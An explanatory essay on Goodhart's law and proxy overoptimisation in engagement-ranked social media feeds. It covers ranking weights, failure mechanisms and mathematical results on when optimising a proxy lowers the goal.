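# Proxy objectives that track a goal until they are optimised: the case of engagement

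## Proxies, goals and how engagement became an objective

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Schools use exam marks in place of learning, and social media companies use clicks, replies and viewing time in place of whatever makes a feed worth reading. The substitution relies on the goal having usually been high when the proxy was high. But that correlation was observed under ordinary conditions, before anyone tried hard to raise the proxy. Once a system pushes the proxy well beyond those conditions, the correlation can weaken or reverse, a tendency called Goodhart's law. One of the largest cases is engagement, a user's action on an item, such as a click, a like, a reply or time spent watching. Most large platforms now order what people see by predicted engagement, and critics have begun to raise the same worry about chat assistants.

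A visitor to an unfamiliar city wants a good dinner but cannot judge the restaurants from the street, so she joins the longer of two queues. The dinner is her goal and the length of the queue is her proxy. Her choice is sensible, because local people tend to queue for good food. If she instead walks the whole city to find the longest queue, she applies more optimisation pressure, which is the strength with which someone selects or produces outcomes for a high proxy score. She is then more likely to end up at a restaurant whose queue is long because it has few tables and a slow kitchen. If many visitors follow her rule, some owners will keep people waiting outside while tables stand empty. Selecting extreme proxy scores and deliberately producing high ones are two of at least four ways in which the correlation between a proxy and a goal can fail. Her dinner may still be decent. Overoptimisation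 starts only when choosing a longer queue gets her a meal that is no better, or worse.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the idea in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". A central bank may watch two economic quantities move together for years and then try to steer one by holding down the other, but doing so changes the conditions under which they moved together.

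Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote on research methods, made a similar point at about the same time, in versions dating back to 1969 and a well-known statement from 1976. He held that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He gave the example of school achievement tests, whose scores are a fair guide to what pupils know under normal teaching. When raising the scores becomes the purpose of teaching, they stop being a fair guide and the teaching itself suffers.

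The sentence most people quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. She was writing in 1997 about audit in British universities, and was condensing a remark that Keith Hoskin had published the year before.

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart says that a predictive relationship tends to break down, whether or not anybody cheats and whether or not the goal itself suffers. Campbell adds people with something to gain and claims that the underlying activity is damaged. He also makes the effect a matter of degree, which the idea of optimisation pressure needs. Strathern's version drops both the degree and Goodhart's "tend to", and taken literally it is false. A sprinter who trains to lower her time over 100 metres does not make the stopwatch a bad measure of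 her speed, since the time is very nearly the goal itself. The difference between the claims affects what counts as evidence about engagement. A finding that clicks no longer predict satisfaction would support Goodhart's claim. Campbell's would need further evidence, such as proof that publishers changed what they produced or that readers ended up worse off.

### From circulation to predicted engagement

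Newspapers and broadcasters used such proxies long before feeds existed. Circulation figures set the price of a newspaper's advertising space, and audience ratings did the same for radio and television, so editors and schedulers had reason to maximise how many people bought or tuned in, regardless of what those people thought of it afterwards. This led to complaints about lurid headlines and about stunts during ratings periods. The pressure was limited because a circulation figure covers a whole edition and a rating covers a whole programme, both arrive after the fact, and a paper that disappoints its readers every morning loses subscribers. A feed, by contrast, chooses each item separately for each person and can adjust the next choice to the last response.

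Many feeds showed posts in chronological order, or nearly so, until their owners switched to ranking by predicted engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) dates the switch to 2016 for both Instagram and Twitter and to 2021 for Reddit. Engagement is a practical measure because the data are plentiful, arrive within seconds, and tie each action to a particular post. Retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, takes months to observe, and it doesn't show which of ten thousand posts caused someone to leave. Surveys reach only a small fraction of users. Another argument for engagement is revealed preference, the idea that people's behaviour shows what they want. If someone keeps opening videos about boats, a company has some reason to think she likes boats.

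### How a feed orders posts

Facebook's feed, according to Meta's public account, ranks posts in a broadly typical way. The system gathers the posts a user could see, then uses thousands of signals, such as how often the user has commented on a friend's posts, to predict how she will respond to each one. More than 100 models make these predictions, which cover clicks, comments, shares, viewing time and her likely answer to a survey question about whether the post was worth her time. The system then combines the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it.

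The core of that last step, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, is typically a weighted sum. For a given user and post,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of one action (a like, a reply) and each w is the weight that the company has attached to it. This sum, together with later adjustments, is the ranking formula.

In 2023 Twitter published part of its code, which gave outsiders an unusual look at how it weighted engagement. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a commentary from a research centre at New York University, the accompanying documentation at first gave a reply the weight of 27 retweets and a like the weight of half a retweet. Twitter then revised the weights, which Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for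 a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. The trade site Social Media Today also gives 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with.

In this example, two posts are candidates for the same place in one user's feed. Post A is a photograph that people like and scroll past. Post B is a provocative opinion that fewer people like but many reply to. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are the revised ones from 2023.

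| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.02 | 0.270 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.075 |
| Total | | | 0.102 | | 0.360 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photograph, yet the opinion scores three and a half times as high. Three quarters of the opinion's score comes from the plain reply term, which has the same value whether the reply is a thank-you or an insult. Under the weights Twitter first published, with 27 for a reply, the opinion would have scored nearly five times as high.

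In January 2026 the company, by then called X, released the code of a rebuilt system. A model derived from Grok, the large language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, now makes the predictions, largely from the user's own recent behaviour. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* puts the input at the last 128 posts with which the user engaged. X withheld the weights "for security reasons", as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the older system had scored posts on actual counts of likes and shares and that the switch to predictions was new. That does not fit the 2023 documentation, which already describes probabilities. According to X, the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

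The weights came out after all on 13 August 2026, in a much larger release. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report on the code, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link, against −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Readers quickly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X corrected them in a note the next day. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, and the predicted probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. A large weight can therefore mean that an action matters a lot or only that it is rare.

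Under the August weights for likes, reposts and replies, the same photograph scores 0.070 and the opinion 0.115. The opinion's score is now about one and two-thirds times the photograph's, down from three and a half times. If the model also predicts a 2 in 10,000 chance that this user will report the opinion, and no chance that they will report the photograph, the opinion's score drops to 0.068 and it ranks below the photograph. The order of a feed can therefore depend on a tiny predicted probability and on a judgement about weights that the user never sees.

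The sum is then adjusted in several ways. According to JOPR's reading of X's code in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post from the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, and a further step spreads similar posts apart. The numbers also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's unconfirmed reading of a later release, Mick puts a like at 0.708 and describes new labels that would remove a post's reply points if it appeared to be fishing for replies, though he could not establish that they had taken effect. The weights alone do not determine what a feed will look like, because the predictions also depend on the data behind them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that two models with the same training data and different algorithms will usually behave more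 alike than two with the same algorithm and different data.

### Four senses of "maximise"

People often say that a platform "maximises engagement". Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from industry and academia, point out that the phrase can refer to four different levels of decision.

| Level | What the company does with it | Typical metrics |
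|---|---|---|
| Company target (topline objective) | Sets goals for the whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, prevalence of content that breaks the rules |
| Team target (holdback objective) | Judges a team's work, usually over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch test (launch objective) | Decides whether to release a feature, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
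| Ranking formula (value function objective) | Orders the items in a feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A holdout is a random group of users who stay on the older system so that the company can measure the longer-term effects of its changes. Quality here means a score that an item receives regardless of who views it, such as a score for clickbait or toxicity.

Companies use the metrics lower in the table as proxies for those above because they are quicker to measure. Suppose an engineer raises the weight on replies. Within two weeks the launch test shows more replies and more views, and the change goes out to everyone. People may come to find the feed quarrelsome and open it less often, but only the holdout can show this, perhaps six months later, when the effect may be mixed with those of forty other launches. A company can therefore optimise engagement in its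 formula while its executives care only about daily users, and its critics and spokesmen can seem to contradict each other even when both describe it truthfully.

Choosing the weights means guessing how each action correlates with long-term retention. Platforms would often like to find the weights that maximise retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to do it. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so companies can try only a few combinations. Observational data are more precise, but they mix the effect of a post with differences between the people who saw it. Workshop participants instead offered rules of thumb. They found that longer, more effortful and more deliberate actions tend to deserve more weight, which fits the low value of a like and YouTube's change in 2012 from clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time.

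### Whose goal

It is still unclear what engagement is supposed to be a proxy for. At least three candidates appear in the debate, often within the same argument, and evidence about one is of little use in assessing the others.

Companies want to retain users and earn money from them, and engagement has served that goal well. Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence, mostly from comparisons with chronological feeds, that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, though they think platforms could raise it further by adding other signals. These comparisons do not show that optimising even harder for engagement would help.

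A user's considered satisfaction is roughly what she would endorse on reflection, as opposed to what caught her eye. Meta claims this goal when it writes that it wants Facebook to be valuable to people over the long term and "not just in the specific moment", and it concedes that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of value. Researchers usually try to measure considered satisfaction through stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked, and in particular through item-level surveys, which ask about one specific post. People may give the answer that flatters them, and few answer at all. Still, when a person's clicks and survey answers disagree, someone has to decide which to believe, and choosing a formula that contains only clicks means believing the clicks.

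A post's effects on society fall partly on people who never saw it. A false rumour about a vaccine may hold a reader's attention, bring him back the next day and seem to him well worth his time, yet harm a neighbour's child. Measures of the reader's response, such as clicks and survey answers, will not detect that harm.

A video can also meet a viewer's needs while producing little engagement. Someone with a leaking tap might find the right two-minute video at once, fix the tap and close the site. She got what she came for, but her low watch time counts against the video.

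## The general argument and four ways a correlation fails

The two-minute video about a leaking tap is one item on which watch time and the viewer's goal disagree. A single item proves little, because a proxy can be wrong about many items and still raise viewers' average satisfaction when a company ranks by it. The argument therefore concerns how that average changes as optimisation pressure grows. The reasoning behind Goodhart's law has four steps, given here with watch time as the proxy and the viewer's considered satisfaction as the goal.

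1. A company compares watch time with satisfaction on videos that people came across for other reasons, such as a friend's recommendation or a chronological feed. It finds that the two correlate.
2. The company starts to rank by watch time, which changes what people see. High-scoring videos that used to be rare become common, and new ones appear that nobody would have made before.
3. The original data contain few of these videos or none, so the correlation is a weak guide to how satisfying they are.
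4. A strong correlation before optimisation therefore does not guarantee that optimising watch time will raise satisfaction.

The four steps do not support the stronger conclusion, which people often draw, that optimising a proxy is bound to damage the goal. If the old data are a weak guide to the new videos, they are no better evidence that those videos are bad than that they are good. Predicting harm requires a further premise, for example that it is easier to keep people watching than to satisfy them. That may well be true of online video, but it is a claim about a particular business that needs its own evidence, and nothing like it holds for the sprinter and her stopwatch.

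The argument is also weaker for an established platform than for a new one. A site that has ranked by watch time for ten years has plenty of data on videos with extreme watch times and can survey viewers about them every month. A correlation measured on this year's feed already reflects this year's optimisation pressure. The correlation becomes unreliable again when that pressure increases, which happens whenever the site improves its predictions, draws on a larger pool of videos or puts more weight on watch time.

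### Three videos

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by the economist Gans (2026), gives a small example of how a proxy can correlate strongly with a goal and still produce a disastrous result. In the example, developers train a language model that can give three outputs. They train it on a reward, a score that stands in for how acceptable each output is. The table below uses videos in place of the outputs and quality in place of acceptability.

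| Video | Share of views before optimisation | Quality (goal) | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. C might be a video that promises to reveal a secret at the end and never does.

Across all views, the correlation between proxy and quality is about 0.88, which would satisfy most analysts. It is so high because A and B account for 98% of views and A scores higher than B on both measures. If each video had a third of the views, the correlation would be exactly zero. A company that checked 50 views at random would miss C more than a third of the time, and in those cases it would find a perfect correlation.

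Gans models training as a trade-off between a higher reward and a penalty for departing from the original mix of outputs. Each output's new share is proportional to

old share × exp(r/λ)

where r is its proxy score and λ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Gans works out average quality for the first and last rows of the next table, and the rows between them follow from his formula.

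| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average proxy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Light optimisation raises quality, as the company hoped, because it mostly replaces B with A. By the time quality peaks, B has nearly disappeared, and the only way left to raise the proxy is to replace A with C. Each of these swaps gains 0.02 on the proxy and loses 0.5 in quality. Overoptimisation begins at that peak, and once λ falls below about 0.008, viewers are worse off than if the company had never optimised. The average proxy keeps rising throughout, so a company that watched only the proxy would see nothing wrong. About three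 quarters of the possible gain in the proxy comes while quality is still improving, and the last quarter lowers quality from 0.86 to 0.40.

Gans chose these numbers to make his point, so the example shows only that such a collapse is possible. If C scored 0.61 on the proxy instead of 0.64, the correlation would still be about 0.9, but full optimisation would show everyone A and raise average quality to 0.9. Two proxies with almost the same correlation can therefore lead to the best video or the worst, depending on how they score an item that makes up 2% of the data.

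### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types, according to what breaks the correlation. They note that several types often occur together. Their examples include windmills and school tests, but each mechanism also occurs in feeds.

#### Regressional: selecting on noise

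Any imperfect measure is open to regressional failure. In the simplest model, the proxy M is the goal G plus random noise. A video's watch time depends partly on how good it is and partly on luck, such as whether it came out on a rainy Sunday. If a feed picks the video with the longest watch time out of ten thousand, it will probably pick one that is good and was also lucky, so the video will tend to be worse than its score suggests. When the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected goal at a proxy score of m is

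E[G | M = m] = ρ²m

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.88, as among the three videos, a video that scores 3 points above average will on average be 2.3 points better than average.

As the score rises, quality rises too, but more slowly, so the gap between them widens. Under these assumptions, a company that optimises harder gets less than it expected but never makes viewers worse off. Video C does so much damage at the same correlation because it has a large error and ranks at the top. How hard a company can safely optimise therefore depends on how common extreme errors are, which theorems about heavy tails address.

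Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional failure as unavoidable, since no measure is exact. A company can still reduce it by measuring more precisely and by discounting scores that rest on little data. A new video liked by 4 of its 10 viewers has a higher like rate than an old one liked by 3,000 of 10,000. If a typical video gets likes from 10% of viewers, a cautious ranker might add 100 imaginary viewers to each video's count, 10 of whom liked it. The rates become 13% and 30%, and the old video moves ahead. More data will remove this kind of luck, but it won't correct a lasting error, such as a title that makes a video look better than it is to everyone who sees it.

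#### Extremal: leaving the observed range

Optimisation can also push the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. One reason the correlation can fail there is that the analyst's model was too simple. Suppose an evening's viewing is worth m − m²/240 to a person who watches for m minutes. Up to half an hour, the second term is at most an eighth of the first, so an analyst with data only on short sessions could reasonably fit a straight line and conclude that longer is better. But the value peaks at two hours and falls to zero at four. Data on longer sessions would have corrected the line.

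The other possibility is a change of regime, where a different process takes over past some point. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the usual relation between measured speed and damage no longer holds in a storm. Reply counts may behave similarly. A post with twenty replies has probably started a conversation, while one with twenty thousand may have attracted a crowd attacking its author. Collecting more data on small conversations would not show where that change happens.

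The natural remedy is to stay close to the observed range, or to leave it in small steps and measure the goal again after each one. Gans gives similar advice for language models, recommending that developers keep λ large where they have to train a preference into the model itself. In the three-video example, stopping at λ = 0.1 achieves about two thirds of the best possible improvement in quality and stays far from the collapse. However, a company cannot use the proxy alone to tell how far is too far.

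#### Causal: moving the proxy without the goal

Causal failure happens when a company's own actions change the relation it was relying on, whereas regressional and extremal failure can happen when it merely chooses among existing videos. For example, designers who notice that satisfied viewers watch for longer might make the next video start automatically. Watch time then goes up because stopping takes effort, while satisfaction stays the same or drops. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher altering her pupils' grades.

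The company may instead interfere with a step between the goal and the proxy. People who enjoy an app remember it and open it, so daily visits reflect enjoyment. Notifications get people to open the app whether or not they enjoy it, and visits then reflect how many notifications the company sent.

Third, the company may act on something that drives both the proxy and the goal. Smooth playback makes people happier and also keeps them watching. Fixing playback for everybody improves both satisfaction and watch time, but it also removes one of the reasons they varied together, so watch time becomes a poorer guide to satisfaction.

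Knowing more does not always prevent causal failure. Someone who understands the wind perfectly still slows it down by building enough windmills. The way to detect causal failure is to run a randomised experiment that makes the proposed change, such as turning on automatic playback for half of all users, and to measure satisfaction separately from watch time. A correlation across existing videos cannot replace this experiment, however large the sample.

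#### Adversarial: when others exploit the measure

Other people with their own aims can also break the correlation. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with a case from colonial Hanoi. In 1902, French officials who feared the plague paid a bounty for dead rats, and later one cent for each tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed tailless rats running through the city, and some residents had begun to farm rats for the reward.

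In Hanoi, the officials' payments gave people a reason to raise the measure. A video site that shares advertising revenue by the view similarly gives creators a reason to adapt to the ranker. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe people who exploit a measure without any such payment. In their model, the company's proxy is M = G + X, where X is unrelated to the goal G, and an outsider favours items that score high on X and also serve his own ends. On a feed that gives replies a large weight, he might be a seller of fake remedies who fills his advertisements with insults. The angry replies lift his posts to the top, so among the highest-scoring posts, a large number of replies is partly a sign of an advertisement.

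A company can respond by choosing measures that are hard to fake, by penalising obvious tricks or by keeping its formula secret, as X did for part of 2026. Keeping a feed's weights secret hinders the seller of fake remedies, but it also hinders anyone who wants to check whether the company favours its friends. In a commentary printed with the article by John and colleagues, the Harvard biologist David Haig observes that clear criteria give those being judged more room to cheat but leave the judges less room for corrupt choices.

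In an appendix, John and colleagues regroup the four mechanisms into two. They treat regressional and extremal failure as problems of inference, in which the relation between proxy and goal is fixed but the optimiser moves to a part of it where the proxy is a poor guide to the goal. Causal and adversarial failure are problems of control, in which somebody's action changes the relation. A company can look for problems of inference in its archive by asking viewers about old videos with very high scores, though only within the range the archive covers. Problems of control will not appear there, because they arise only after the company has acted.

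### Is proxy failure inherent?

John and colleagues, whose fields include neuroscience, economics and ecology, argue that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any system that pursues a goal. They apply the idea to school boards, addiction and the mating choices of peahens. In their scheme, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. For social media, they name the company as the regulator, entertainment as one possible goal, clicks and time on the platform as the proxy, and videos and other content as the agents. Videos have no intentions and cannot cheat, but under this theory proxy failure can still occur because the ranking selects among them.

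The theory applies when the agents' scores have consequences for them and the system is complex enough that some causes of the proxy are partly independent of the goal. A search for higher scores will then sooner or later find ways to raise the proxy that bypass the goal, and John and colleagues suggest that these often take less effort. A prediction of harm needs this kind of premise, but part of the support for it is still conjecture. They acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that proxy and goal are less likely to coincide in more complex systems.

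Their claim is also milder than the word "inherent" suggests. They count any divergence between proxy and goal as failure, and they write that the pressure towards it "does not guarantee failure". The goal may directly cause the proxy, as with an animal's signal that a weak individual cannot fake. Scores may inflate for everyone and still put candidates in the right order. The regulator may itself be under pressure, as when a firm whose managers chase misleading indicators loses money and eventually closes. Such competition gives a platform a reason to drop a proxy that drives its users away. It gives much less reason to drop one that leaves them dissatisfied but still coming back, or one that harms people who never use the platform.

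*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 20 commentaries and a reply. Bruce Burns, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, compares proxies with everyday rules of thumb. A doctor who sorts heart patients with three quick questions is using a proxy, but the questions don't become less accurate with use. Burns thinks this is because the doctor and the hospital want the same thing, and he concludes that the cure for proxy failure may be to align people's goals rather than find a better measure. John and colleagues agree that shared goals help when people have them. But they point out that failure can also occur when the agents have no goals at all, and they seem right. Aligning goals would help with the seller of fake remedies, if he could be persuaded, but it would not help with video C.

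José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist in Madrid, argues that the problem lies in the goal. Ideas such as justice or safety have no single correct translation into a measure, he says, so it makes little sense to say that a particular measure of them succeeds or fails. He thinks institutions can keep using loose measures for centuries because people are content with an illusion of progress. In Hanoi, he adds, the impossible goal was to recreate France in the tropics, and the rat count was a small part of it. This is a serious objection for engagement, because considered satisfaction is the same kind of idea. In their reply, John and colleagues accept that measures of abstract goals will always be imperfect, but they think blaming the goals goes too far, because an imperfect measure can still bring people closer to something worth having. They also deny that a system has one correct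 goal, so a feed can serve its shareholders even when it fails its users.

Researchers also disagree about whether several proxies are safer than one. John and colleagues argue that a system that consistently picks the better of any two options must behave as if it had a single score, however many measurements go into it. A feed that adds survey predictions to its clicks still sorts posts by one number, and that number is still a proxy. Zeb Kurth-Nelson of Google DeepMind and his co-authors counter that a changing variety of proxies protects against the excesses of any one of them, much as hunger, thirst and other drives keep each other in check. In response, John and colleagues concede that a mixture of measures can reduce or delay failure even when it adds up to one score, and that a system that gives up strict consistency can let its proxies pull in different directions.

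Jakob Kapeller, an economist, and three colleagues raise the objection most relevant to evidence about engagement, which is that many proxies are simply bad, without any feedback that makes them worse. Scientific publishers earn profit margins of 20 to 40%, helped by public subsidy and the unpaid work of researchers, so their profits were never a good measure of what they contribute to science. John and colleagues respond with a distinction that their original article lacked, between open failure, where the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimisation, and closed failure, where optimisation makes it poor.

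A survey in which people regret many of their clicks is compatible with either an open or a closed failure. Clicks may always have been a poor guide to satisfaction, and the survey would then have given much the same result before any feed ranked by them. Showing a closed failure requires evidence that the gap between clicks and satisfaction widened as feeds relied more on clicks. The two diagnoses can also call for opposite responses. According to John and colleagues, relying more on the proxy may still bring the goal closer in an open failure, but tends to make matters worse in a closed one.

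## What the mathematics proves about optimising a proxy

Whether relying more on a proxy brings the goal closer depends largely on the errors the proxy makes. The simplest model is the one already given for regressional failure,

M = G + X

where the error X is whatever raises or lowers the proxy M apart from the goal G. A company optimises by showing only the videos that score above a threshold, and a higher threshold means more optimisation pressure. Several theorems describe how the average goal among those videos changes as the threshold rises.

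### Normal errors

Suppose that G and X are independent and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then half of the variation in scores comes from the goal and half from error.

| Videos shown | Average proxy | Average goal | Correlation among these videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
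| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

The correlation between the proxy and the goal drops by nearly half at the first step and keeps falling, but the average value of the goal still rises half as fast as the proxy, as the formula for regressional failure predicts.

The correlation falls because the ranking has removed most of the differences in score. The standard deviation of the proxy falls from 1.41 across all videos to 0.58 in the top tenth, while that of the goal falls only from 1 to 0.76. When scores are close together, errors have more influence on their order. An analyst who studied only the videos a feed already promotes might find that watch time barely predicts satisfaction and conclude that the proxy had failed, even though the ranking was working well.

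El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive a formula for this decline and show that the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. The formula is accurate only for very strict selection. For the top tenth in this example, it gives 0.90, but the true value is 0.38.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, which in these theorems means that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every error is at least 0.1, and the chance of an error above x is (0.1/x)³. Doubling x then makes errors above x eight times rarer, however large x is. Under a normal distribution, errors above four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than errors above two, and errors above eight are about 50 billion times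 rarer than errors above four.

The proxy in this example looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.96.

| Videos shown | Average proxy | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.12 | 0.72 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.79 | 0.61 |
| Top one in a million | 15.5 | 0.52 |

The goal peaks when the company shows about the top 8% of videos. When the threshold m is above 1.1, the average goal is m/(2m − 1), which falls towards one half, the average with no selection, as m rises.

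With a threshold of 2, a perfect video needs an error above 1 to pass and a worthless one needs an error above 2, so the perfect video is eight times as likely to pass. With a threshold of 10, the perfect video needs an error above 9 and the worthless one needs an error above 10, so the perfect video is only 1.4 times as likely to pass. A very strict threshold therefore selects videos with extreme errors, almost regardless of their quality.

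The same reasoning shows that the damage is limited. As long as the errors are independent of the goal, a better video needs a smaller error to pass, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. The average goal among the videos shown therefore cannot be lower than the average of all videos, whatever the distribution of the errors, although heavy-tailed errors can erase everything a company gained by optimising.

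El-Mhamdi and Hoang also work out what happens with other tails. In the borderline case, where the errors are exponential with the same standard deviation as above, the goal would level off at 0.91 as selection became stricter. When the goal has a heavy tail too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If superb videos are more common than videos with extremely large errors, the highest scores mostly belong to superb videos, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide.

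El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough warning, that selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. By this rule, even a correlation of 0.99 would not justify selecting less than the top 14%. The rule can be too cautious. In the example above, it would stop at the top 30%, although the goal keeps improving until selection narrows to the top 8%.

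### Weak, strong and benign

Researchers have named these outcomes but do not always use the names in the same way. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, revised the terms that El-Mhamdi and Hoang introduced a year earlier.

| Term | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Not defined as a separate case | Among top scorers, proxy and goal stay correlated, and the goal approaches its maximum |
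| Benign | Not used | The correlation goes to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The correlation among top scorers goes to about zero, so further optimisation is useless | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The correlation among top scorers turns negative, so further optimisation does harm | The average goal approaches its minimum |

The example with normal errors is weak under the 2024 definition and benign under the 2025 one. The heavy-tailed example is strong under the 2024 definition, because the goal falls after its peak, but only weak under the 2025 one, because the goal ends at 0.5, above its minimum of 0. Saying that a system faces "strong Goodhart" can therefore mean that the company should have stopped optimising earlier (2024) or that it will end up with the worst possible videos (2025).

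### Errors that depend on the goal

Optimising the proxy can push the average goal below its starting point only if the errors depend on the goal. Suppose 80% of videos are honest, with a goal value of 1, and 20% are bait, with a goal value of 0. The errors are normal with mean zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.2 for honest videos and 0.8 for bait, which fails badly about as often as it succeeds. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71, the same as in the example with normal errors.

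With no selection, the average goal value is 0.80. Showing only the top 70% raises it to 0.95, because most bait falls below the cutoff. The average is 0.88 in the top 10%, drops below 0.80 at about the top 5%, and is 0.41 in the top 1%. In the top 0.1%, almost all the videos are bait. Two proxies with the same correlation and light-tailed errors can therefore have opposite effects, depending on whether the largest errors belong to bad videos. Video C caused harm in the same way in the three-video example.

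El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the average goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. At every level of the goal, the errors average zero and have the same variance, but their tails are heavier for worse items. So an analyst who checked whether the proxy was biased against good videos, or less precise for bad ones, would find nothing wrong.

In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to accompany low goal values, and the average goal value falls towards zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because under their model a large error is then even stronger evidence that the goal value is low. How the errors relate to the goal can therefore matter more than how heavy their tail is.

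Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that dependence makes no such difference when goal and error both have light tails. That is too broad. Their proof covers variables that are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of the two is also normal, and for which the goal varies more than the error. In the bait example both tails are light, but the variables are not jointly normal, and the goal goes to its minimum. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give another exception. Their proxy is exact for very good and very bad items and noisy only for middling ones, so the highest scores almost all go to middling items. The average goal then settles at one standard deviation above the mean instead of rising without limit. (They give the figure as zero, but the calculation gives one.)

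### What a proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without random error, because it ignores something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with limited resources and several valuable attributes, where an optimiser's objective covers only some of them.

Suppose a feed shows 100 videos a day, each either gripping or useful. The viewer's satisfaction is √g + √u, where g and u are the numbers of gripping and useful videos, so each extra video of one kind adds less satisfaction than the one before. The proxy counts only gripping videos.

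| Gripping | Useful | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The company starts with 20 gripping videos, and at first adding more makes viewers happier. Beyond 50, each additional gripping video replaces a useful one that was worth more to viewers. The optimiser will remove any number of useful videos to add one more gripping video, even though its objective doesn't penalise useful ones.

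Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, under two conditions, optimising a fixed proxy that leaves out at least one attribute will eventually push the goal below any level one names. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Both conditions matter in the feed. If satisfaction were g + u, with no diminishing returns, it would be 100 for every mix and optimisation would do no harm. If the company guaranteed 30 places to useful videos, the optimiser would stop at 70 gripping ones and satisfaction would be 13.8, still better than at the start. Unlimited damage requires an attribute that can keep getting worse, but the number of useful videos cannot go below zero, so satisfaction never drops below 10 here even without the guarantee.

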